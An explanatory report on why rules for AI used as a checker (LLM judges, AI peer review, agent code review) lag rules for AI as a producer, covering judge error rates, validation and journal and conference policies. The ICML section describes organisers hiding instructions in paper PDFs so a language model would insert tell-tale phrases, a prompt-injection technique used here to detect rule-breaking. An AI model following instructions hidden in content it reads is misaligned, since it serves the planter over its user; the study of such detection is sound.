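# Why governance of AI as a checker lags governance of AI as a producer

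## What does it mean for AI to be a checker, and how could one tell that its rules lag?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write code, scientific manuscripts, financial accounts and answers to people's questions. They also check such work by reviewing code, assessing papers, helping to audit accounts and grading other AI systems' answers. Laws, professional standards and company policies cover both activities, though not always in the same way. It is hard to tell by impression whether the rules for AI that checks work lag the rules for AI that produces it, because the two jobs go wrong in different ways and a rule that suits one may do little for the other.

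One software team at OpenAI used AI to both produce and check its code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent (a language model that can run tools and edit files by itself). An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared codebase. Codex then reviews its own change, asks other AI agents for more reviews, answers their comments and revises until every agent reviewer approves. Often it also merges the change itself. People may review the pull request but don't have to. In five months the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests this way, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product.

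A producer is an AI system, or a person using one, that makes a piece of work. A checker is an AI system that judges work made by someone or something else. One system can fill both roles. Codex reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI, where most technical staff also write code with it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted 208,145 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in which one AI product was both author and reviewer. They looked only at AI reviews, so people may have reviewed many of the same changes. They also warn that two products may run on the same underlying model, and one product may run several. This matters because a producer and a checker built on one model may have shared errors, meaning they tend to go wrong on the same items.

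A gate is a check that work must pass before it can go forward. Lopopolo's team keeps few gates that block a merge outright, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents work faster than people can follow. But Codex has instructions to keep revising until the AI reviewers approve, so the review loop still works much like a gate. The rules of code review should determine whether that approval is enough.

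### How a language model judges

A language model has no fixed standard of good work until someone gives it one. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) treats a judge as one model combined with one prompt that contains the criteria. Changing either the model or the prompt creates a different judge, which may make different errors.

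OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a tool that the company is phasing out, gives an example. The material is a model's answer, which the software puts in a prompt next to a reference answer. Under the rubric, or set of grading criteria, the judge gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning and 0 for anything else. The verdict is this number, which the judge returns with its reasoning steps. The threshold, here 0.5, turns the number into a pass or a fail. "Somewhat similar" answers fail if the threshold is higher and pass if it is lower, so changing it changes the checker's mistakes even when the model stays the same. Small engineering choices also matter. If the judge returns something that is not a number, the software records a zero, so a garbled verdict counts against the answer.

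The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels, developed with domain experts, with explicit criteria for each level. A model that uses a rubric to score another model's output is an AI judge, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" in technical writing, where LLM stands for large language model.

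AI judges are attractive because they cost little. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of prompting them to grade essays, biology answers and attempts to extract harmful content. The simplest, a single rubric in a single prompt, did best. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the rubric into many small criteria made the grading worse. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends nearly the opposite, a separate judge for each dimension of quality. The two recommendations concern different tasks and may both be sound, but nobody can tell which suits a new task without measuring how well each works.

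### What a checker gets wrong

A checker's miss rate is the share of faulty items it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound items it rejects. Anthropic describes a false alarm on CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents, in which an automatic grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and ran the model being tested in a less restrictive setup, its score rose from 42% to 95%.

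A checker can have a low false alarm rate (the share of sound items it rejects) and still have a high miss rate (the share of faulty items it passes). *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested AI judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Even the best judges of the time, which recognised over 96% of valid outputs, caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A single accuracy figure can hide a high miss rate. If nine items in ten are sound, a checker with a 4% false alarm rate and a 75% miss rate gives the right verdict about 89% of the time.

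People who rely on checked work mostly want to know how much of what got through is faulty. Let w be the faulty share of the work coming in, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Of everything that comes in, a share w·m is faulty and gets accepted, and a share (1 − w)(1 − f) is sound and gets accepted. So:

faulty share of accepted work = w·m / (w·m + (1 − w)(1 − f))

Doctors do the same calculation when they estimate how likely a patient with a negative test is to be ill. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* uses Bayes' rule to derive the negative predictive value, which is one minus this probability. It covers the case where the test's error rates are reliably known and only the prevalence of the disease is uncertain. With an AI checker, both error rates and the prevalence of what it checks for may be unknown.

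Suppose 1,000 code changes come in and 100 are faulty, so w is 0.1. The checker has a miss rate of 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, so it accepts 20 of the faulty changes and 810 of the 900 sound ones. About 2.4% of the 830 accepted changes are faulty. If the producer gets worse and 400 of the 1,000 changes are faulty, the same checker accepts 80 faulty changes and 540 sound ones. The faulty share of accepted changes rises to about 13%, although the checker's error rates have not changed.

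The formula also shows that a high rejection rate is no evidence that a check works. If a checker accepts faulty and sound items at the same rate (m = 1 − f), the share of faulty items is the same among those it accepts as among those it receives, however many it rejects.

The pass rate also differs from the share of work that is sound. In the first example, 83% of the changes pass but 90% are sound. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a judge with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the pass rate overstates the sound share when less than 75% of the work is sound and understates it when more than 75% is. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true share as (pass rate − m) / (1 − m − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. In the example, that is (0.83 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.9.

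### Validation, and what a check replaces

Everything in the last few paragraphs depends on someone having measured m and f. Validation means measuring them against trusted labels, usually from people, on the kind of material the checker will be used on. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) ranks the ways of getting these labels. The strongest is a reference standard that experts create independently of the judge, and a weaker one is to have experts review a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards. The review also notes that a judge is itself a language model, so nobody can assume its validity. Its scores may be consistent because it keeps making the same error.

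In one case that Lee and colleagues calculated, only about 200 labelled examples were needed to estimate the corrected score to within an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the sample must include enough faulty items to estimate the miss rate. If only one item in ten is faulty, 200 random items will contain about 20 faulty ones. Validators therefore often oversample faults. Biskupski and Kleber, for instance, built test sets with similar numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs.

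That design is sensible, but its results can mislead, as medical statisticians know well. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against reading predictive values directly off a study that oversamples the sick. In the worked example, 18% of the work the checker accepts would be faulty on a half-faulty test set, against 2.4% in use. The error rates from the test can still be used, but the real value of w has to go into the formula. The error rates also carry over only if the material is similar, so a judge validated on school programs has no known miss rate on banking software.

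How much a missing validation matters depends on whether the AI check adds to existing checks or replaces one. An added check can waste time with false alarms, but its misses let through nothing that the older checks would have stopped, as long as the people doing those checks stay as careful as before. When an AI check replaces or reduces an earlier check, usually a human one, the AI's miss rate takes the place of the old one. Guidance often fails to separate the two cases. Dev and colleagues recommend AI judges to "replace or augment" nonexpert graders in large evaluations, although these are very different uses of an unmeasured checker. They do urge benchmark developers to validate against domain experts before deployment. Anthropic advises close calibration with human experts at first, and only occasional human review once the system is robust. On that path an added check gradually becomes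 a replacement, and there may be no specific point at which anyone decides to make that change.

### Five questions for either role

To compare the rules for producers with the rules for checkers, one can put the same five questions to each.

1. Is there a rule? Laws, professional standards, journal policies, contracts and binding company procedures all count. A habit does not.
2. Does the rule address accuracy, or only confidentiality, disclosure and responsibility? A ban on pasting a manuscript into a chatbot protects a secret. A duty to disclose AI use tells readers what happened. Human sign-off, a rule that a named person stays responsible for a decision in which AI took part, settles who answers for it. None of these puts any limit on a miss rate.
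3. Does anyone have to validate the system before using it? For a producer, this means testing it on the sort of work it will make. For a checker, it means measuring both error rates. Advice is weaker than a requirement: the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators that they should validate AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample, but its document is a best-practice guide.
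4. Does anyone monitor performance in use? Vendors update models, teams edit prompts and the faulty share of incoming work moves, so a good result in January may mean little by June. Monitoring needs records, which is one reason the same guide asks evaluators to keep logs of the judge's work as well as of the tested model's.
5. Can anyone detect a breach and punish it? The answer can differ by role within one field. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could identify AI reviewers more completely than AI authors, because the major reviewing tools post under their vendors' accounts, while an author's use of AI may leave no mark. A human referee who privately asks a chatbot for a verdict and retypes it leaves very little to find.

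"Lag" can mean three things. The rule for checkers may have come later than the rule for producers. It may be narrower, for example covering confidentiality where the producers' rule also covers whether the work is right. Or it may be less enforced. A journal might publish both its AI policies on the same day, allowing authors to use AI if they disclose it and verify the results, but banning reviewers from using it at all. The reviewers' rule is no later, and it is stricter. But if the editors make an exception for their own AI tool and nobody has to measure how often it misses errors, the rules for checking are narrower on accuracy. If the editors also cannot detect reviewers who ignore the ban, those rules are less enforced as well.

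The comparison can also contradict the claim that rules for checkers lag. A field might regulate its checkers first, or hold them to a tested standard that no producer has to meet. If neither checkers nor producers have to show that they are accurate, the field has a gap in its rules, possibly a dangerous one, but its rules on accuracy are no weaker for checkers than for producers.

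## Do journals and conferences regulate AI reviewers less than AI authors?

Mostly they don't. Nearly all leading journals have rules for authors who use AI, and by 2026 most had rules for reviewers too. The rules for reviewers are often stricter. Authors can usually use AI if they disclose it, but the same journal may forbid reviewers to use it. However, the rules for reviewers mainly protect the confidentiality of unpublished manuscripts, and few concern whether an AI system's review is right.

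In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few outside experts, who criticise it and recommend whether to publish it. Research funders review grant applications in much the same way, and the large annual computer science conferences select papers as journals do in other fields. The author is the producer, the reviewer is the checker, and acceptance is the gate.

### Which rules came first?

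Rules for authors came first, but only by a few months. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Springer Nature announced that its journals would not accept a language model as a credited author (reproduced in NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT*, 2023). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations most medical journals subscribe to, introduced its first rule requiring authors to disclose AI use in May 2023, according to Cheng and Wu's *Policy framework for the utilization of generative AI* (2024).

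By then some reviewers were already using ChatGPT. UKSG (2023) reposted a news story about a conference that April, where a scientist called the chatbot indispensable for drafting critiques of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other listeners nodded. On 23 June NIH (2023) banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and announced that every reviewer would have to sign a revised confidentiality agreement. NIH explained that nobody can be sure where an AI tool sends or stores what people type into it. That December, the US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) similarly warned that the agency could not stop an outside AI system from recording and sharing non-public information.

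Publishers took longer to write rules for reviewers than the grant agencies NIH and the National Science Foundation did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mollaki in which only two of ten publishers mentioned AI in their peer review policies, although rules for authors were already established. The leading medical journals moved faster. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Peer Review Among Top 100 Medical Journals* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that 78 of the 100 had guidance for reviewers in the summer of 2024. Rules for reviewers therefore came later than rules for authors, but in medicine the delay was short.

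### How many journals have each rule?

In *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, Kirby, Calvert and colleagues (2026) read the July 2025 author instructions of the top 100 neurology journals. Ninety-seven barred AI tools from authorship and 96 required authors to disclose AI use, but 93 allowed AI help with writing and 77 allowed AI-generated content. The figures are somewhat lower in *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (2026), which found that 78 of 100 journals banned AI authorship and 79 required disclosure. Rules for authors are less common outside the leading journals. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, He and Bu (2026) examined 5,114 journals across disciplines and found that 70% had an AI policy.

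In 2024, 46 of the 78 medical journals with AI guidance for reviewers banned them from using it. The other 32 allowed it if the reviewer kept the manuscript confidential and respected the authors' rights. Fichtl and colleagues collected newer policies in May 2026 from 63 leading conferences on AI and language processing and 48 high-impact medical journals.

| Policy on AI in reviewing | AI conferences | Medical journals |
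|---|---|---|
| Reviewers may not use AI | 13 | 28 |
| Reviewers may use AI in limited ways | 32 | 18 |
| The venue runs AI reviews itself | 1 | 1 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |

Only one of the 48 medical journals had no reviewer policy, so rules for reviewers are now about as common as rules for authors in leading medical journals. AI conferences are more permissive, and more than a quarter have no reviewer policy. Fichtl and colleagues think the difference is explained by medicine's older institutions for publication ethics, above all ICMJE. They did not count author policies at the same conferences, so we can't tell from their figures whether those conferences regulate authors more than reviewers.

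Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *From policing authors to stewarding science*, argue that rules on AI in peer review lag behind rules on AI in authorship. They compared 11 medical journals and two umbrella bodies, ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), on six points: AI authorship, help with writing, figures, peer review, disclosure and enforcement. They concluded that peer review was "the least governed domain". Their sample was small and hand-picked, and they say it isn't representative.

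Their comparison table also supports a milder conclusion. Seven of the 11 journals have a rule on reviewers' use of AI. Two of the other four, both Brazilian, have no explicit AI policy for authors either. Only the *Chinese Medical Journal* and the *Journal of Korean Medical Science* regulate authors' use of AI but not reviewers'.

The table's entry for ICMJE is out of date. It lists no guidance on AI in peer review, but ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in January. That section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, covers reviewers, editors and publishers as well as authors. It recommends that none of them upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree, and that all of them disclose which AI tool they used and why. It also recommends that journals adopt a policy along these lines and tell their reviewers about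 it. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched the literature also in January and may have coded the older recommendations, but their article came out in August.

Their entry for *The Lancet* is also doubtful. They record it as allowing reviewers to use AI, but *Publish well in anesthesiology* (2026) lists it among the journals that ban large language models from peer review entirely. Elsevier, which publishes *The Lancet*, already prohibited reviewers from using AI when Li and colleagues checked in 2024.

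*Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use in Manuscript Preparation* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) provides better evidence for a lag because it covers the rules for authors and reviewers at the same journals. Of 29 orthopaedic and general medical journals with an AI policy for authors, 28 required disclosure but only 13 addressed peer review.

That second number is probably too low. Fourteen of the 29 journals belong to Elsevier, Springer Nature or Wiley. Guanlin Li's *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) studied public policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and ethics bodies, including these three, and found that all ten had a position on reviewers' use of AI. Three more of the 29, *JAMA*, *PLOS Medicine* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, have reviewer rules in the table by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which brings the total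 to at least 17. Kelly and colleagues mainly studied instructions for authors and may have missed rules that publishers keep on separate pages for reviewers.

### What do the reviewers' rules protect?

Journals' rules on reviewers' use of AI mainly protect the manuscript. Of the 78 medical journals with guidance in 2024, 75 gave confidentiality as a reason for restricting AI and 71 prohibited uploading manuscript content. Li and colleagues also recorded whether journals mentioned that AI may produce incorrect, incomplete or biased information, but they identified confidentiality as the main reason. In *Zero Risk Is Impossible*, Matsubara (2026) finds that most guidelines use nearly the same sentence to ban uploading the manuscript to tools "where confidentiality is not assured". He would also keep reviewers' reports out of AI tools, because outsiders cannot confirm that an AI company has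 deleted an uploaded file.

Confidentiality was still the first concern in November 2026, when the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal renewed their ban. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI and JCI* Insight refers to two recent disputes in which researchers suspected that an AI company's discovery had drawn on their work with its chatbot. The companies deny it. The editors cite the disputes as a sign of researchers' unease about what happens to information they give AI tools.

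This worry is reasonable, but a rule based on it doesn't ensure that the review is accurate. Suppose a reviewer runs a language model on her own computer, sends the manuscript to no one, and discloses that she used the tool. She has met ICMJE's conditions on confidentiality and disclosure, but the model may still have missed an error that invalidates the paper. An outright ban would also protect accuracy by keeping the model's mistakes out of the review, though only when reviewers obey it.

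Some rules mention accuracy, but they rely on human sign-off and don't require anyone to measure how often the AI system is wrong. ICMJE makes both authors and reviewers responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) sets out a more detailed policy for the *International Journal of Eating Disorders*. Reviewers are fully responsible for what they submit and must check AI-assisted text for bias and oversimplification. The journal recommends AI only for minor jobs such as proofreading, and tells reviewers never to rely on it to assess a study's methods.

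The rules for authors also rely on human sign-off, but are somewhat more detailed. Almost all the journals that Kelly and colleagues studied make authors accountable for checking AI-assisted content. About 62% also address fabricated or incorrect content, and 48% tell authors to verify AI-generated references. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the publisher PLOS asks authors to explain how they evaluated the validity of the AI tool's output. This is the closest any of these rules comes to validation, and it applies to AI as a producer. PLOS has no equivalent for reviewers because it bans them from using AI, but a journal that allows them to use it could easily ask for the same explanation.

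A journal or conference could also test the AI tools itself. Fichtl and colleagues had three AI models from 2025 review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, in the versions that the human reviewers had seen. The human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.8 from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 7.9 from both of the open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3. Generous scores would matter less if the models still ranked good papers above bad ones. GPT-5 did so to some extent, scoring accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.53 for human reviewers. Llama scored rejected papers very slightly higher than accepted ones.

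A reviewer whose scores don't distinguish good papers from bad ones adds nothing to the check, however detailed the reviews are. The experiment can't show that these models were that poor, because the conference's decisions are an imperfect guide to quality and depend partly on the human scores, which makes the human reviewers look better in the comparison. Newer models may also do better. Still, the three models differed a great deal, with GPT-5 raising 46% of the concerns that human reviewers had treated as essential, against 22% for Llama and 26% for Qwen. A policy that allows "AI assistance" without mentioning which system, or how well it works, treats all three alike.

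Rules for reviewers are also hard to enforce. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who had run or helped to run reviewing at AI and human-computer interaction conferences. It found that unclear policies left individual academics to interpret and enforce the rules. One senior reviewer described being told to make sure that other people's reviews weren't AI-generated, on top of the usual work.

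### Authors must disclose, but what should reviewers make of it?

Guanlin Li writes mainly about a different gap, in how reviewers treat authors who have followed the rules. Nine of the ten organisations require authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth, the AI ethics conference AIES, bans text written by a language model. None tells reviewers how to weigh a disclosure, so a reviewer could ignore it, take it as a sign of laziness or object to AI on principle. None has a specific way for authors to complain if they think a disclosure counted against them.

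Of the nine publishers, only Wiley states that using AI to develop a manuscript "is not grounds for rejection", and the statement is in its guidelines for authors, not in those for reviewers. Wiley's reviewers are also the least likely to need it, because Wiley collects disclosures of AI use in the cover letter, which only editors see. The other eight publishers put disclosures in the manuscript, where reviewers can see them.

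Li cites an experiment in which disclosing AI help lowered the average rating of a manuscript and made ratings vary more, especially when AI had generated content. Disclosure may therefore raise reviewers' false alarm rate, which gives authors who expect this a reason not to disclose.

Many authors seem not to disclose their AI use. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study in which 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 biomedical journals disclosed any AI use, while surveys put actual use at 50–76%. Fear of reviewers may be only part of the reason, since Kelly and colleagues point out that authors may not know what counts as reportable use. Policies have also done little to slow AI writing. He and Bu found that it grew sharply in journals with and without a policy, with no significant difference between them.

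Li wants reviewers' guidelines to state that disclosed AI use is not by itself a reason to reject a paper or lower its score. Reviewers could still use the disclosure to decide what to check. Language models invent references, for example, so a reviewer who learns that one helped with the literature review has good reason to check the citations. Under Li's proposal, the reviewer could still mark the paper down for a specific problem in the work itself.

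### What rules cover the tools that publishers run?

Journals that ban reviewers from using AI may still use it themselves. Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, wrote in June 2026 that publishers increasingly rely on AI to find manipulated images, plagiarism, strange citation patterns and fake papers sold by businesses known as paper mills. STM, a trade association for publishers, offers this kind of screening through its Integrity Hub. Vicario calls it inconsistent to screen submissions with AI while forbidding reviewers to use similar tools, and thinks bans lead reviewers to hide their use rather than stop. Her team helps build AI screening tools, so she isn't neutral.

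Confidentiality is a fair reason to treat a publisher's own AI tool differently from a reviewer's use of a public chatbot, because the publisher can control where its system sends a manuscript but not what a reviewer pastes into a chatbot. It doesn't justify holding the publisher's tool to a lower standard of accuracy. Practice also varies among editors. One editor who commented on Vicario's article reported a ban on using AI even to check formatting and references.

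Some venues use AI to review papers as well as to screen them. Every main-track paper submitted to the AI conference AAAI in 2026 received one review written by an AI system and labelled as AI-written, and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* has its own AI reviewing scheme. *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals* (2026) proposes having AI review a paper before an editor considers it. The editor could then send the paper to outside experts, return it for revision or reject it.

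The proposal describes AI as an addition to peer review, but for a paper rejected after the AI review, it would replace peer review. If the AI wrongly reported a problem and the editor believed it, the paper would never reach the experts who might have noticed the AI's mistake. An image scanner that only passes suspicious figures to an editor carries less risk because it is an added check.

ICMJE's section on AI covers all of these uses, unlike most policies. Abulibdeh and colleagues call editors' own AI tools an emerging blind spot, because existing policies rarely specify which uses are acceptable, whether journals should disclose them or how much weight an editor should give the result. Under ICMJE's principles, publishers must protect the manuscript, disclose the tool and its purpose, and take responsibility for accuracy. They don't have to measure the tool's miss rate or false alarm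 rate before using it, or keep checking it afterwards.

Kelly and colleagues recommend that journals screen every submission with AI-text detectors that are "both sensitive and specific", meaning that they rarely miss AI text and rarely flag human text. They also note that detectors wrongly flag a meaningful share of heavily edited prose. A journal could follow this advice and disclose the detector as ICMJE asks without ever learning how many honest authors it had accused.

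## What happens when reviewers use AI, whatever the rules say?

Many reviewers use AI, including some who have agreed not to, and few of them tell the journal. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,645 researchers in which 53% of reviewers had used AI during peer review, though only 19% had used it for analytical tasks such as assessing a study's methods. The JAMA Network's medical journals have asked reviewers about AI use since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that reviewers declared it only 0.9% of the time, even at the journal with the highest rate.

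The clearest evidence of how rules affect reviewers' use of AI comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences. In 2026 it ran a ban and a more permissive policy side by side, punished reviewers who broke the ban, and randomised part of the assignment so that researchers could compare the two policies.

### What did ICML allow, and whom did it catch?

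ICML banned AI in reviewing altogether in 2025. For 2026, after surveying past reviewers, it wrote two policies. The conservative policy prohibits AI at every stage, except where it is built into ordinary tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy lets reviewers use AI to understand the paper, find related work and polish a review they have written. They may not ask it to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. They must also choose a tool that doesn't train on what they enter and that limits how long it keeps the data. Under both policies, the reviewer is responsible for everything in the review. Like most journal rules, the two policies cover confidentiality and human sign-off but set no standard for how well the AI has to work.

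Authors could insist on the ban for their own paper, and 29% did, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). About half of the reviewers were happy with either policy, a third preferred the permissive one and 16% preferred the ban.

In March 2026 the organisers announced that they had caught hundreds of reviewers breaking the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that the organisers had hidden instructions in each paper's PDF that a language model would see but a human reader wouldn't. The instructions told the model to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew a random pair for each paper from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. A person then inspected every flagged review.

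The ICML organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people. Fifty-one reviewers had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed them from the reviewer pool. The heaviest penalty fell on reviewers who were also authors. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper they submit, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this rule. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions.

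The detection method was itself a checker, with a very low false alarm rate and a high miss rate. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review written under the ban. But the method mainly caught people who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review. Reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the answer or noticing the hidden text, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Some models also ignored the hidden instructions. The organisers caught fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 11,000 reviewers who worked under the ban.

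Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier of AI-written text. For papers under the ban, Pangram classed only 52% of reviews as human-written, although the hidden instructions had flagged 1.5%. Neither figure is the true rate of rule-breaking. Classifiers often mistake human reviews polished with AI for AI-written ones. Polishing a review with a chatbot still broke the ban, but using a grammar checker with built-in AI did not.

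NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, hid similar instructions in submitted papers later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, found the hidden text in a paper and at first rejected it, because he thought its authors had planted the text to win a favourable AI review. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it.

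ICML enforced its ban more firmly than journals usually enforce any rule about AI, but it checked only whether reviewers had complied. Agarwal and colleagues write that "we are not making a judgment call about the quality of flagged reviews", so reviewers faced the same penalty whether their AI-written reviews were excellent or useless.

### Did the choice of policy change the reviews?

Kim and colleagues randomised papers and reviewers separately. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, they moved a random 10% to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban reviewed those papers, while the rest could have reviewers from either group. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviewers and recommend a decision, rated the quality of the reviews.

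| Outcome | Moved to the ban (1,686 papers) | Left under the permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average quality rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Acceptance, scores and confidence barely differed between policies. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings, and an earlier experiment had found that padding a review with useless text raised its ratings.

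For the second comparison, Kim and colleagues selected reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one. They randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. In 940 cases, reviewers from both groups reviewed the same paper. The permissive group wrote slightly longer reviews, but the two groups gave almost identical scores, and area chairs rated both groups' reviews about equally.

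The experiment can't rule out that AI harms or improves peer review, because it compares policies and many reviewers in both groups used AI. Pangram classed 48% of reviews from the randomised reviewers under the ban as human-written, against 35% from those under the permissive policy. If the policy changed how only about one review in eight was written, the average difference between the groups would be only an eighth of AI's effect on those reviews. The experiment's margin of error would then allow for AI changing an individual score by up to about half a point on the six-point scale. Reviewers' own accounts suggest that their behaviour differed much more between the two policies. If those accounts are right, the margin of error allows for a change of only about a tenth of a point.

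We also can't learn much about accuracy from equal averages, because two groups of reviewers can accept the same share of papers while accepting different ones. To find out whether AI made the reviews more accurate, the researchers would have needed to know which papers contained serious errors and count how many each group caught. They didn't have that data, and they warn that AI-assisted reviews may look better to area chairs without containing more accurate information.

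### What did reviewers admit to?

After the review process ended, 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% said they had used AI anyway. The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had caught, so this figure does not include them. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used AI and 36.5% had used it in at least one forbidden way, most often to brainstorm criticisms or questions. About 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

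The respondents were a small, self-selected share of the programme committee, and winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented. Weighting the answers to correct for the awards hardly changed the results. Reviewers who had broken the rules often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what the rules allowed.

The rules were least clear about using AI to check accuracy. Around 41% of reviewers under the permissive policy had used AI to check whether a paper was technically correct, a use that Kim and colleagues class as neither allowed nor forbidden. Area chairs had no specific guidance on AI, even though their recommendations count for more than a single review. Nearly half of the 160 who responded had used it, many of them to combine the reviewers' opinions and a few to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

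Human sign-off relies on reviewers verifying the AI's output. Among reviewers who used AI, 84% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. But only 83% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, although ICML held every reviewer responsible for the entire review.

Three-quarters of AI users also said it had saved them time. They could have saved time and still verified its output carefully if the AI mostly polished their wording, since anyone can quickly reread a sentence they wrote themselves. That is less likely if the AI checked a proof, because a reviewer can only confirm that it missed nothing by checking the proof again. One respondent who avoided AI thought verifying its output would take about as long as doing the work themselves. Another, who had used it, admitted that it may sometimes have changed their final judgement. People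 are also poor judges of their own reviewing. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews.

### What did AAAI learn by labelling its AI reviewer?

The AI conference AAAI used AI openly rather than privately, giving every main-track paper a labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI review supplemented at least two human reviews, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewers. Authors whose papers reached the second round could reply to it.

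The system ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in stages, five of which examined the paper's story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, compared it with the paper and revised it. A second AI model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected whatever it flagged. This screen couldn't catch scientific mistakes because the second model wasn't given the papers.

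Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 ratings of individual AI and human reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the reader hadn't considered. They did worse on overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions. 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

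These ratings are opinions from people who chose to respond. Authors submitted 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the averages partly reflect who answered. Authors also preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, which may be because the AI couldn't recommend rejecting their papers.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on known faults. They took papers accepted at the previous year's conference, had a language model insert one weakness into each test copy, and counted how often the AI review identified it. For comparison, they gave the same papers to a language model with one simple prompt.

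| Type of planted weakness | Caught with one simple prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All 783 weaknesses | 43% | 64% |

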